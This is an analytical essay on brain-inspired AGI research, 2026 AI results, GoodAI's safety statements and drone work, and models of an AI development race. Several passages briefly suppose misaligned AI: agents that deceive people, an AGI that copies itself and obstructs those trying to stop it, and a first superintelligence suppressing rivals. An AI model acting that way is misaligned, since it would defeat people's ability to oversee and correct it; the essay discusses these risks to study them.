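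He also doubts that people could keep a strong AI as a tool even if its motives were good. Suppose a baker asks an AGI for advice and makes every decision herself. A competitor could tell a million AGIs to start 100,000 businesses and run them without human help. Checking their decisions would slow them down, and the competitor would lose to someone who checked less. A law against AI-run companies might not help, because a human could sign the paperwork while an AI decided everything.

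When people say that "we" will stop or adapt, Byrnes often asks who "we" are, and the same question is awkward for him. If George had switched to studying motivation in 2024, other scientists could have kept studying the cortex. Byrnes may think his appeal has a better chance than a treaty because so few people do this research. So far, he doesn't seem to have persuaded George, to whom he wrote. McCaleb announced in February 2026 that Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came to Astera with George, would lead development of world models for long-range planning, which is very close to the work Byrnes wanted to postpone.

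### Language models after the results of 2026

Byrnes and George both expected language models to fall short of AGI, by which Byrnes meant AI that can do innovative science and found and run companies on its own. George compared language models to airships, and companies like OpenAI to the firms that built the zeppelins. He compared himself and researchers like him to the Wright brothers, whose machine was still much worse but would eventually overtake the airships. Byrnes was less certain and tended to add "who knows". In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that over 95 per cent of people in his own field of AI alignment, safety and governance disagree, and see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

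The results of 2026 weaken the part about science most. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. A computer verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Humans still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies, so the systems weren't working entirely on their own. But anyone who in 2024 counted such a proof as innovative science should now accept that AI can do a large share of the work.

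Another result concerns the abilities that brain-inspired researchers say are missing, which McCaleb listed in February as long-range planning, learning from a handful of examples, and coping with situations unlike the training data. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by having an AI explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and gives its score as 99.9 per cent (*GPT-6 Astra*). AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, and reached the higher score only with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

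The gap between those scores suggests that lasting memory matters a lot, as George's side would expect. But engineers added this memory using an adapter, without needing a new theory of the cortex. That fits what OpenAI's Sam Altman told Forbes in January, that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than one sweeping change.

Nobody has yet shown an AI founding a company and running it for years without help. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, don't suggest that it could. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios's *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The AGI Society points out that he didn't give a definition or a test. The Australian Computer Society reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC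 benchmark, had tested Astra and wasn't claiming that it was AGI.

Byrnes revised his position in June, before Astra and the November proofs. He regretted writing that language models would "plateau". He wrote that each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no chess program is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others, which might be the ones that matter.

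The comparison is weaker than it was in June. A chess program only plays chess, whereas a single family of AI now does mathematics, writes software and masters games it has never seen. But most of these tasks have answers that someone can check. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". Building up a company over ten years isn't well defined in that way.

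Aaronson also gives a reason to distrust lists of missing ingredients. When he was young, many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* thought that intelligence depended on a mind's ability to refer to itself. Engineers never built this ability into language models, yet the models now talk about themselves better than most people would. Planning and judgement could also emerge without being built in.

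Byrnes would probably disagree, because he believes that developers can't turn the training of a language model into the kind of continual learning that people do throughout their lives. He has never published his full case against language models and doesn't plan to, but he has made one prediction that outsiders could check. He expects language models always to be worse than people at the research that leads to a new kind of AI, and to help with it only as much as good programming tools do.

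George doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Astra or the proofs. His last known view on the subject is the doubt about transformers that Forbes reported in March, in the article carried by QOSHE. McCaleb said there that transformers probably do only one part of what a brain does, which is prediction, and that planning, decision-making and motivation are still missing.

A middle position is that AGI might need something new but still build mostly on the advances behind today's chatbots. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, and treats the history of AI as a family tree in which neural networks, deep learning, transformers and step-by-step reasoning branch off one after another. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex), likewise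 expected AGI to be a language model with some extra parts attached.

Byrnes says it hardly matters for alignment whether humans, AIs or both invent the next paradigm. But it does matter for the order of research. If AI systems can help discover the cortical algorithm, there will be less time to solve alignment first, and one scientist's restraint will make less difference. If a language model with extra parts becomes AGI before anyone understands the cortex, Herd's work will be more useful than anything in this dispute. The results of 2026 don't refute Byrnes's argument, but they make it less likely to apply.

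### Is brain-like AI easier to keep safe?

McCaleb's answer differs from Byrnes's. He thinks understanding the brain could itself make AI safer. He writes that nobody can reliably explain why today's models make the decisions they do, or build one whose goals stay aligned with human values in circumstances it wasn't trained for. He told Forbes that a more brain-like system would be easier to understand than "this kind of abstract mathematical thing". George hopes that such systems will be more transparent and controllable as well as more efficient.

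McCaleb also expects brain-like systems to be more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive, but such systems could still have goals that humans wouldn't approve of. A burglar, for example, perceives a house much as its owner does and may understand the owner very well. People can usually predict each other because they share drives such as hunger, shame and affection, and George's published research problems don't include giving those drives to a machine. An AGI with an artificial cortex and unfamiliar drives could be as alien as a transformer in its goals, which matter most.

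Brains are also hard to interpret. Neuroscientists can't tell from looking at a person's brain whether that person intends to keep a promise. An artificial cortex might leave no written record of its reasoning, whereas language models write out much of theirs. That text doesn't always match the real process, but people can at least check it against what the models do.

A fair test would compare two agents of about equal ability, one brain-inspired and one a transformer. Researchers could plant a hidden bad goal in each and ask a separate team to find it by examining the agent's internals. They could then change the environment and see which agent's goals shifted more. If the brain-inspired agent did better on both tests, and kept doing better as the agents became more capable, McCaleb would have real evidence. Astera hasn't published anything like this. George's earlier success with CAPTCHAs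 is evidence that brain-inspired programs can learn from few examples, which is a claim about capability. Astera's best published work on reading an AI's internal state comes from Simplex and is about transformers.

Astera also hopes that a science of intelligence will reveal which routes to AGI are dangerous. This is plausible in principle. For example, researchers might find that agents which learn their own reward from experience soon begin to deceive people, while agents with a fixed reward don't. But such a finding would help only if it came before anyone built a dangerous agent, and if other developers acted on it.

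Scientists sometimes learn that a line of research is dangerous by pursuing it. Nielsen began his talk with Castle Bravo, an American bomb test of 1954. The designers were outstanding scientists with a good theory, but they expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. Byrnes is trying to find the dangerous assumptions on paper, but so far neither he nor Astera's builders have shown that one brain-like design is safer than another.

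### Neuroscience that might help safety more than capability

Byrnes doesn't want neuroscientists to stop, but he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem are much better to study than the cortex. Knowing how a few cells in the hypothalamus make an animal long for company could help someone write a reward function without revealing how to build a machine that learns physics.

He takes a similar view of connectomics. In 2024 he wrote that some routes to alignment might need a wiring map of a whole human brain, though he thought one was decades away. Such a map would also cover the cortex, but if the cortex repeats one procedure, a small sample might be enough to understand it, and the rest of the map would add little. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, someone would have to trace each of the hundreds of cell groups. By that reasoning, a complete map would help people designing drives more than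 people designing intelligence. The reasoning fails if the cortex is less uniform than Byrnes and George believe.

Knowledge that helps with alignment is hard to separate from knowledge that helps build a capable AGI. Byrnes's account of compassion depends on learning circuits he calls short-term predictors. A safety researcher needs to know how these circuits learn, and so does an engineer who wants an agent to work out which of its actions earned a reward. Curiosity is another example, since an AGI probably needs it to become capable at all.

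This is harder if motivation is one of the things transformers lack, as McCaleb told Forbes, because discovering how the brain produces it would remove an obstacle to AGI. Byrnes would answer that a capable machine doesn't need the drives behind compassion and fairness. So studying social instincts, as he chose to do, probably fits his rule best.

Most of Astera's neuroscience doesn't seem to follow Byrnes's ranking. McCaleb describes Tsao's programme as decoding how the brain constructs perception and intelligence. The institute is therefore spending heavily on the part of the brain that Byrnes would leave until later.

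### Nielsen's criticism

Nielsen doubts that safety knowledge can be separated from dangerous knowledge. In the talk, which he gave at Astera in January 2026 and on which Byrnes had commented, he argued that any deep enough understanding of the world can be used for good or harm, and that people who learn to control a system to improve it can very often make it worse in the same way. Quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A company that designs viruses to deliver gene therapy has to learn how to get them past the immune system, and the same knowledge would help someone design a pandemic.

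Nielsen argues that alignment research has sped up AI, because the training methods that made chatbots polite and obedient also made them easy to sell, which brought in money. He believes that nearly all the alignment work at the leading companies serves their business in this way. He expects more capable AI to discover dangerous technologies faster than society can build defences against them, even if every system does exactly what its user wants. He worries most about cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" that a small group could use to kill huge numbers of people.

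He also thinks that safeguards inside an AI are too easy to remove. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But they released the model openly, so Nielsen thinks anyone could train it on those viruses and undo the precaution. He compares an aligned AI to a match that can't burn the wrong things. People prevent fires with fire codes, better materials and alarms rather than with such matches, and the United States spends more than $300 billion a year on these measures by one estimate. He wants a similar effort to protect the world from what AI will make possible, and he treats controlling AI systems as only one part of it.

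Byrnes's research is open to this criticism. If he found a good reward function and published it, another team could copy the cortex's learning algorithm and give it a crueller reward function, and his theory of compassion also explains spite. A working solution to alignment would remove the best reason not to build brain-like AGI.

The best reply is that an AGI with bad motives, unlike a match, could plan, copy itself and obstruct the people trying to stop it, so it would undermine the defences that Nielsen wants to build. Those defences need either trustworthy AGI or no AGI, and alignment is necessary, though not sufficient, for AGI to be trustworthy. Nielsen largely accepts this, since he still wants someone to work on keeping AI from going rogue.

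His point about business also applies less to Byrnes than to the large companies. A reward function for a machine nobody has built earns no money, and it doesn't help anyone build the machine sooner unless it contains one of the drives an AGI needs to learn. The objection will become stronger if George's team succeeds, because Astera or somebody else would then have a use for the reward function.

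Nielsen's argument counts more against George's position than Byrnes's. If deep understanding of intelligence is dangerous whoever holds it, then a theory of how the cortex learns is about the most dangerous kind, and its discoverer can't restrict it to good uses. George could answer that someone will find the theory anyway, but Nielsen rejects that fatalism. He thinks people will never invent most possible technologies, and that their ideas and institutions determine which ones they do invent. Byrnes's request to George rests on the same assumption, since it would be pointless if the order of discovery were already fixed.

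## GoodAI's general-AI research and its safety statements

Marek Rosa, who founded GoodAI in Prague, planned his research in roughly the opposite order to the one Byrnes recommends. In December 2015, he outlined the abilities his company's AI needed first, such as learning from a single example and generating sequences (Rosa, 2015). He left "goal alignment (safety, ethics)" to future roadmaps, along with language, reasoning and curiosity, treating it as another advanced ability to add once the simpler ones worked.

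Sales of the video game *Space Engineers* gave Rosa the money to hire researchers. His studio, Keen Software House, had sold more than four million copies by September 2017. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, says he started GoodAI in January 2014 with $10 million of his own money and employed 20 researchers by late 2017. Radio Prague International's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1* dates the public launch to July 2015 and reports that the company hoped to reach its goals within as little as ten years. GoodAI's research page quotes Rosa describing general AI as a lifelong dream he had pursued since he was 15.

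Like McCaleb at Astera, Rosa funded both AGI development and safety work, though with about a hundredth of the money McCaleb has committed to AGI. Rosa was also GoodAI's chief executive and chief technology officer.

### A child at school rather than a cortex

*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) gives the fullest account of the early research. It treats intelligence as a way of searching for solutions to problems, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. A newborn trying to get to an airport would almost certainly fail, because there are far too many things she could try. If her parents first taught her to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she could then learn to get there. GoodAI called this gradual learning and planned to teach its AI the same way in a "School for AI", a simulated toy world with simplified physics.

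In a 2017 paper on the company's public contest, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, turned the idea into two tests. Their measure is the number of steps an agent takes to solve a task. Written out in words, the tests are:

steps on task 3 after learning tasks 1 and 2 < steps on task 3 from scratch

steps on task 2 after learning tasks 1, 2 and 3 ≤ c × steps on task 2 after learning tasks 1 and 2

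An agent passes the first test if, for example, it needs 10,000 steps to learn a task from scratch but only 2,000 after learning two simpler ones. Feyereisl and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove the agent is building on old skills. The second test checks for catastrophic forgetting, which Obelisk also set out to overcome. The agent passes if it can still do the second task nearly as fast as before, where the constant c sets how much slowing is acceptable. No agent entered in the contest solved all of the evaluation tasks.

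This research was only loosely brain-like. Rosa and Feyereisl drew on Jean Piaget's work on child development to order their AI's skills. They were willing to borrow from evolution, animal brains or any other useful system, and they wanted their framework to work with any kind of AI. They found neuroscience very interesting but listed it among work that wasn't immediately relevant to their main topics. George, by contrast, wants to find out how the cortex learns and build a system that learns the same way.

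GoodAI's theory was less biological than the name of its software, Brain Simulator, suggests. In December 2016, GoodAI released School for AI, an update to Brain Simulator that let users train their own AI designs and measure how well those designs learned. A second program, Arnold Simulator, was for neural networks whose structure keeps changing, according to AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*. A developing brain also changes its structure, but Rosa and Feyereisl's main reason for growing a network was efficiency, because a program that starts small has fewer numbers to adjust at each step.

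GoodAI's design resembles Byrnes's picture more closely in its division between what programmers write and what the AI learns. Rosa and Feyereisl expected to hard-code a few very general abilities and have the AI learn almost everything else. But these abilities were ways of learning, such as reusing old skills, and included nothing like compassion or a wish for approval. The design therefore had a Learning Subsystem and very little of a Steering Subsystem.

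### The safety argument in the 2016 framework

Rosa and Feyereisl thought gradual learning would make an AI safer. In their view, a machine that had been taught many skills would probably reuse them when given a new goal, rather than invent new behaviour that might be harmful. For example, a child who can walk and open doors will walk to the airport instead of trying to fly. They cite Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, agents that choose among reasonably good actions instead of seeking the best one, so they had read at least some technical alignment research.

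The argument has some force for a simple machine, but a machine can combine harmless skills into a harmful plan, just as a child who can walk and open doors can leave the house at night. The protection would also weaken as the AI improved. Rosa and Feyereisl expected it to learn to explore efficiently on its own and then to keep improving itself until it surpassed people. They also list the same habit as a possible weakness of their approach, since a child who always walks might never discover that flying is better. So a developer who wanted a more capable AI would have a reason to remove the habit meant to keep it safe.

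Rosa and Feyereisl come closest to Byrnes's subject when they discuss reward. A teacher would at first correct the AI with a built-in error signal. The AI would learn to connect that signal with praise and criticism in ordinary language, until the teacher hardly needed the signal. They admit they have no guarantee that the AI would then keep behaving as expected and not "descend into chaos", which is close to Byrnes's worry about planted desires. GoodAI had noticed a real alignment problem, but none of the six next steps at the end of the paper deals with it directly.

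### A safety roadmap and a safety team

The framework also included plans for a "futuristic roadmap" that would set out, step by step, how GoodAI would keep general AI safe and deal with the risks it met on the way. This committed GoodAI to planning in public, but Rosa and Feyereisl's description of the roadmap includes no condition under which GoodAI would delay a system or stop work on it.

GoodAI partly did what it had proposed. The research roadmap it released with the framework in November 2016 had one part on the AI's design and another on its lessons (Rosa, 2016, *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*). In September 2018 GoodAI followed it with a safety roadmap, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, which works through three scenarios for an imaginary company in a race to build AGI. Such scenarios can be useful, but outsiders can't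 hold GoodAI to the decisions the imaginary company makes in them.

Rosa and Feyereisl also described their ideal staff as five groups, one of which was an AI Safety team. The team would study a safe path for the company's technology, reduce threats to its staff and to humanity, build an alliance of researchers committed to safe AI, and work on the futuristic roadmap. Most of that is policy and diplomacy, so someone on the team might never test whether one of GoodAI's agents kept its goals after the teacher stopped correcting it. It is unclear whether GoodAI ever filled the team, and the company may have employed people on technical alignment.

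GoodAI's known safety work fits that description, consisting mainly of roadmaps, public statements and a contest on avoiding an AI race. The company also did outreach, such as co-hosting a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, discussed with Charles University. Of the four degrees of commitment, GoodAI clearly reached published statements and outside contests. There is no good evidence that it went further by having safety researchers work on its own agents, though it may have done so without announcing it.

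### The AI Roadmap Institute

Rosa and Feyereisl proposed an independent AI Roadmap Institute to compare their plans with other groups'. It would collect the plans, translate them into a common form and show where they agreed or left gaps. Some roadmaps would cover how to build general AI, and others how to keep humanity safe before and after it arrived. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* gives the institute's purpose as "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence".

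In a 2016 conference abstract, Rosa promised that the institute's main product would be a single, constantly updated visual summary of the field that also marked unsolved problems in ethics and safety. The institute was active by February 2017, when the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo wrote a guest post for its blog. The 2018 safety roadmap was much narrower than the promised summary because it mainly covered the AI race.

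Rosa and Feyereisl hoped that the institute and their other proposals would bring about truly intelligent machines significantly faster. But a good map of what AGI still needs would help every laboratory decide what to work on next, including the careless ones. Nothing in the scheme made the safety knowledge arrive first, so it wasn't differential development. Rosa and Feyereisl might have answered that laboratories which share their plans trust each other more and have less reason to race, which is a reasonable hope.

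### The letter on autonomous weapons

In August 2017 Rosa signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which concerned weapons that choose their own targets. Founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, also signed. The signatories warned that such weapons could become a third revolution in warfare and asked governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". An accompanying press release called for an international ban, but Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the letter itself was more cautious. GoodAI (2017) announced that it supported a ban.

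The letter did not commit GoodAI to anything. The signatories asked states to act and said many of their engineers were eager to give technical advice, but they didn't promise to refuse military work themselves.

A fortnight later, Rosa (2017) explained his view in more detail in *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons*. He was most afraid of cheap, intelligent drones that someone could fit with explosives and produce by the million. He put the price of an army drone at about $100 and the cost of each American soldier sent to Afghanistan at $2.1 million, so a million drones would cost $100 million and a million soldiers $2.1 trillion. The comparison is crude, since a $100 drone can't do most of what a soldier does, but it shows why he expected armies to be tempted by such drones.

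Rosa wanted to ban only armed robots that decide on their own whom to kill, not all military robots. Some people object that other countries would ignore a ban. Rosa replied that the police manage to fight the mafia without copying its use of torture and kidnapping.

Rosa was worried about people using obedient machines to kill, which is quite different from Byrnes's concern. Solving alignment wouldn't help, since a drone that followed its orders perfectly would make the problem worse. In the same post he criticised "doomsday tweets" and warned that panic could damage AI research. He also announced the contest on the AI race, which went ahead and, unlike the letter, required GoodAI to spend time and money.

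### From general AI to language-model agents

By 2023 GoodAI was building its agents on language models. In a July post on Rosa's blog, the company described agents with personalities that learn from feedback and store long-term memories. It put them into a game called *AI People*, whose alpha version came out in September 2024. That same year, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted a GoodAI paper on testing long-term memory.

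By then, Rosa openly opposed slowing AI down. In GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), translated from Slovak and published in April, he called demands for a slowdown silly and thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone. In August, a post on his blog stated that GoodAI was "deeply committed to the advancement of safe AGI". These views are compatible, but neither the interview nor the post contains a promise that outsiders could check.

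Memory is the part of GoodAI's current work that most resembles its original programme. GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory*, the company's homepage in April 2026, describes agents that learn throughout their lives and use every new experience to improve. This is again gradual learning, but with a language model in place of a growing network. Obelisk made a similar move in 2025. Herd's worry that memory could change an agent's goals also applies here, but GoodAI's short description of its aim covers only performance.

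### Drones

GoodAI's other main interest is groups of agents that work together. Rosa (2023) wrote that the company's focus was "multi-agent collaboration, no matter what the agent is", though he mostly meant drones. GoodAI's Groundstation software lets one person run several drones, and the company reported in December 2024 that South Africa's aviation authority had approved it for remote flights. GoodAI's *Embodied collectives* describes safety as a human right, but it uses the word to mean protection from crime and other physical dangers and does not connect it to the goals of an AI.

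GoodAI's newest project began with four engineers, who spent four months building two prototype drones and a prototype charging dock. *Prometheus* (Rosa, November 2025) announced that GoodAI was spinning the project out as GoodAI Swarm Robotics. The drone's software turns what the camera sees into a written description and sends it to a language model, together with the goal. The model returns a command, such as to take off or move to a certain point, and a separate controller on the drone carries it out. This design does not depend on how brains learn. In the 2025 prototype the model ran in the cloud, and the company wants to move it onto the drone so that the drone can work where there is no signal.

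In the biography beside that post, Rosa writes that he founded GoodAI to develop AGI, help humanity and understand the universe. He lists his current interests as a *Space Engineers* sequel, its game engine, *AI People* and autonomous agents. He had once hoped that ten years would be enough, and those ten years ended that summer.

GoodAI's 2026 product page, *Prometheus*, covers ordinary safety measures, such as propeller guards and tests in smoke and narrow corridors, but doesn't discuss AGI safety. GoodAI plans to start with search and rescue and industrial inspection. It also calls the system "dual-use by design", seeks investment from defence funds, and is open to military uses that fit European security and democratic values.

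GoodAI's drone work doesn't strictly contradict Rosa's 2017 position. The company hasn't announced a weapon, and the military use it describes most clearly is carrying supplies where an enemy is jamming signals. A person would remain in command by setting each mission's goals and limits. But a drone that works without a radio link may be unable to consult that person after take-off, so human command could amount to instructions given beforehand. GoodAI is also trying to make the drones cheap and plans to license the software to other manufacturers. The drones would have the properties that worried Rosa in 2017 except for explosives, which a customer could add.

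His answer to the argument that others will build such things anyway also seems to have changed. In 2017 he gave the example of the police, who don't copy the mafia. On its product page, GoodAI writes, "This tech will exist; the question is who builds it and where." The company could remove much of the doubt by ruling out drones that select human targets and including that condition in its licences. Neither the announcement nor the product page includes such a rule.

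## GoodAI's 2018 contest on the AI race: rules, entries and results

In 2018 GoodAI offered the public $15,000 in prizes for ideas on how to deal with an AI race, in which the reward for being first tempts all developers to skimp on safety. Developers end up in such a race if several of them believe that someone will build a dangerous technology anyway, because each then has a reason to build it first.

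The contest was the second round of GoodAI's General AI Challenge, which began in February 2017. GoodAI set aside $5 million for prizes over several years, hoping to speed up the search for safe AGI (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, *Avoiding the Precipice*, 2017).

The first round was about gradual learning, the subject of GoodAI's own research. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, an agent exchanged bytes with a test program, which sent back signals about how the agent was doing. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but GoodAI received 13 entries, of which only eight included an agent. The jury chose no winner and split a $7,000 second prize among four finalists. According to Rosa, they included a former astronaut and a software engineer who had spent over 150 hours of his evenings and weekends on his entry.

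### How GoodAI arrived at the question

GoodAI prepared the second round with workshops. At the first, in Prague in May 2017, a small group discussed how a race might unfold before anyone built AGI. GoodAI had already drawn a chart of the choices that would face the first company to build it. The group suggested that developers start by cooperating on matters with little commercial value, to build trust. It also proposed a kind of AI safety helpline, where any developer could get advice without having to say who they were or what they were building.

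Afanasjeva and colleagues planned two juries. Experts would pick the most promising ideas, and industry leaders would then judge the top ten. The second jury could have shown whether companies were willing to adopt any of the ideas, but GoodAI later replaced both juries with a single panel.

In October GoodAI held another workshop in Tokyo. Participants included researchers from Cambridge and Beijing and the safety funder Jaan Tallinn. Some questioned whether a race was bad at all, since competition can make people focus and bring out the best solutions. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote in their report of the meeting that they wanted to manage the race rather than avoid it, so they would look for a replacement for the title "AI Race Avoidance". They also warned that fearmongering could lead to overregulation.

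The Tokyo report assumes that developers were then racing only to build better specialised AI. It suggests that a "winner takes all" race might begin about 15 years later, once developers were competing to build recursive AGI, which improves itself.

### A model of the race

Afanasjeva and colleagues took their account of the danger partly from a short mathematical paper with a similar title. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins:

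score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, each have a capability between 0 and 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's, and e = 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning. If Red then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9 more to Red than losing, so Red gains 0.009. But in the half of cases Red would have won anyway, the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so Red makes the cut, and Blue does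 the same because it faces the same choice.

The teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from another cut has also fallen to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss. The winner then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, Red would gain no more than it lost by making the first cut from total safety, so neither team would make it and there would be no risk.

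Knowing each other's progress changes what the teams do. Suppose both know that Red's capability is 0.7 and Blue's is 0.5. Red is ahead, but if it is too careful, Blue can overtake it by dropping precautions. The safest Red can afford to be is its lead divided by the enmity:

Red's safety = (0.7 − 0.5) / e

With e = 1, Red's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. With e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent. Blue could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but that win would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to Blue. Losing to Red is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so Blue lets Red win.

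Red might have a larger or smaller lead than this. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams could have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to be reckless, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be very cautious without endangering its lead. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge, the risk is 80 per cent.

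This is awkward for GoodAI, which wanted developers to be open about their plans. Publishing a roadmap that reveals a team's progress could make the race more dangerous, but openness might also build trust. In the example, going from ignorance and full enmity to full knowledge and half the enmity would reduce the risk from 50 to 42 per cent, so GoodAI's approach could still work if it made rivals much friendlier. The anonymous helpline fits the model better, because it would spread safety knowledge without revealing anyone's progress.

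The model is deliberately simple. In it, precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some also make a product more reliable. Teams in the model also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might be able to. Most of the contest entries GoodAI rewarded were about how to reach or enforce such an agreement.

### Rules and judging

The contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and was open to anyone. GoodAI asked for solutions to two problems: developers might neglect safety or break agreements in order to move faster, and a small group might keep the benefits of AI for itself. Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only the first problem. Each entry needed a summary of at most two pages, and the full version could be any length. Entrants could propose a policy, analyse the race or suggest a better way to study it.

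GoodAI received 59 entries, from 194 registrations in 41 countries. Rosa (2018), who was one of the judges, says in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that GoodAI's staff read all the entries and drew up an anonymous shortlist for the judges. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names the other judges as Danit Gal of Keio University, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai, which invested in AI start-ups. While the contest was open, Yampolskiy published a paper on possible arms races for AGI and how to manage them, *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018).

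The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points on each of the five criteria listed in GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*: impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Acceptance meant how likely the people involved were to agree to the idea. Integrity meant how ethical it was, and ideally a solution would not disadvantage anyone. An idea could therefore earn as many points for being acceptable to developers as for improving humanity's future. For example, a strict limit on the leading laboratories might have scored well on impact but would probably have lost points on acceptance, and perhaps on integrity.

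The three top entries won $3,000 each and the three runners-up $2,000 each. The judges concluded that none of them was a complete solution.

### Would a careful winner be enough?

Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer, won one of the top prizes for an entry about mitigating the problems of the race. He was also trying to build brain-inspired AGI, which he wanted to be safe and easy to inspect, and to have something like emotions. He believed that anyone who wants to build AGI should start by learning neuroscience, and that deep learning would not lead to it.

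His approach to building AGI is relevant to Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that research should favour methods that give little advantage to developers who skimp on safety. Building an AGI that is easy to inspect might be one such method, because checking it would take less time. But this would help only if such an AGI could compete with less transparent systems, and most developers have since chosen deep learning.

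Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger won another top prize for a classification of ways to make AI safe everywhere. They and the ethicist Brian Patrick Green later published what appears to be an expanded version, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019). It calls a solution local if it makes one AI safe and global if it prevents any AI on Earth from being dangerous. Alignment is a local solution, because even if one company aligned its AGI perfectly, another could still build a dangerous one.

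This identifies a gap in the race model, which ends when the first team wins. Turchin and colleagues ask what would stop the next team, and they sort the possible answers into four groups:

- People ban advanced AI or otherwise prevent its creation.
- The first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from building another.
- Many AIs keep each other in check and stop any that goes rogue.
- People join with AI, for example by enhancing their own minds.

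Turchin and colleagues found serious problems with the first two. The world had only about 200 chip factories, so closing them could slow AI down, but the computers people already owned might be enough to build it. An international agency could enforce a ban only if it had powers close to those of a world government, and they doubted that countries would agree to that without a spectacular accident. If countries relied on the first AI to stop all others, governments would have a reason to turn it into a weapon, which could increase enmity and so make the race more dangerous.

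Their classification is more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for choosing one. For example, a laboratory that promises to align its own AGI should also be able to explain what happens when a less careful laboratory builds one. Byrnes faced this difficulty when he assumed that other teams would soon follow the first.

### When would two countries cooperate?

In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Aldana (2018) focuses on how the United States and China each decide whether to join an agreement on safe development or go ahead alone. Aldana mainly argues that the decision depends on what each government believes about the benefits and harms of AI, and that different beliefs can create very different situations.

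Suppose two governments both value a beneficial AI at 10 and expect a harmful one to cost 9. They think a joint project has a 90 per cent chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 10 per cent chance of producing a harmful one. If either country works alone, its chances are 50:50. They would divide the benefits of a joint project equally. If both cooperate, each expects:

0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6

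If one government secretly builds its own AI as well, it expects an extra benefit of 5 and an extra harm of 4.5, which brings its total to 4.1, slightly more than it would get by cooperating. But if both governments abandon the agreement, each expects −4, because each now has to worry about the other's AI as well as its own. Game theorists call this Chicken, because each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does.

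If both governments estimated the harm from a harmful AI at 12 instead of 9, each would get 3.3 from cooperating and only 2.3 from cheating, so neither would want to cheat, even though the technology was the same. Aldana therefore suggests persuading the public and political leaders that AI could be catastrophic. In the race model, the harm from a disaster is fixed and known to everyone, so the model leaves out this way of changing the outcome.

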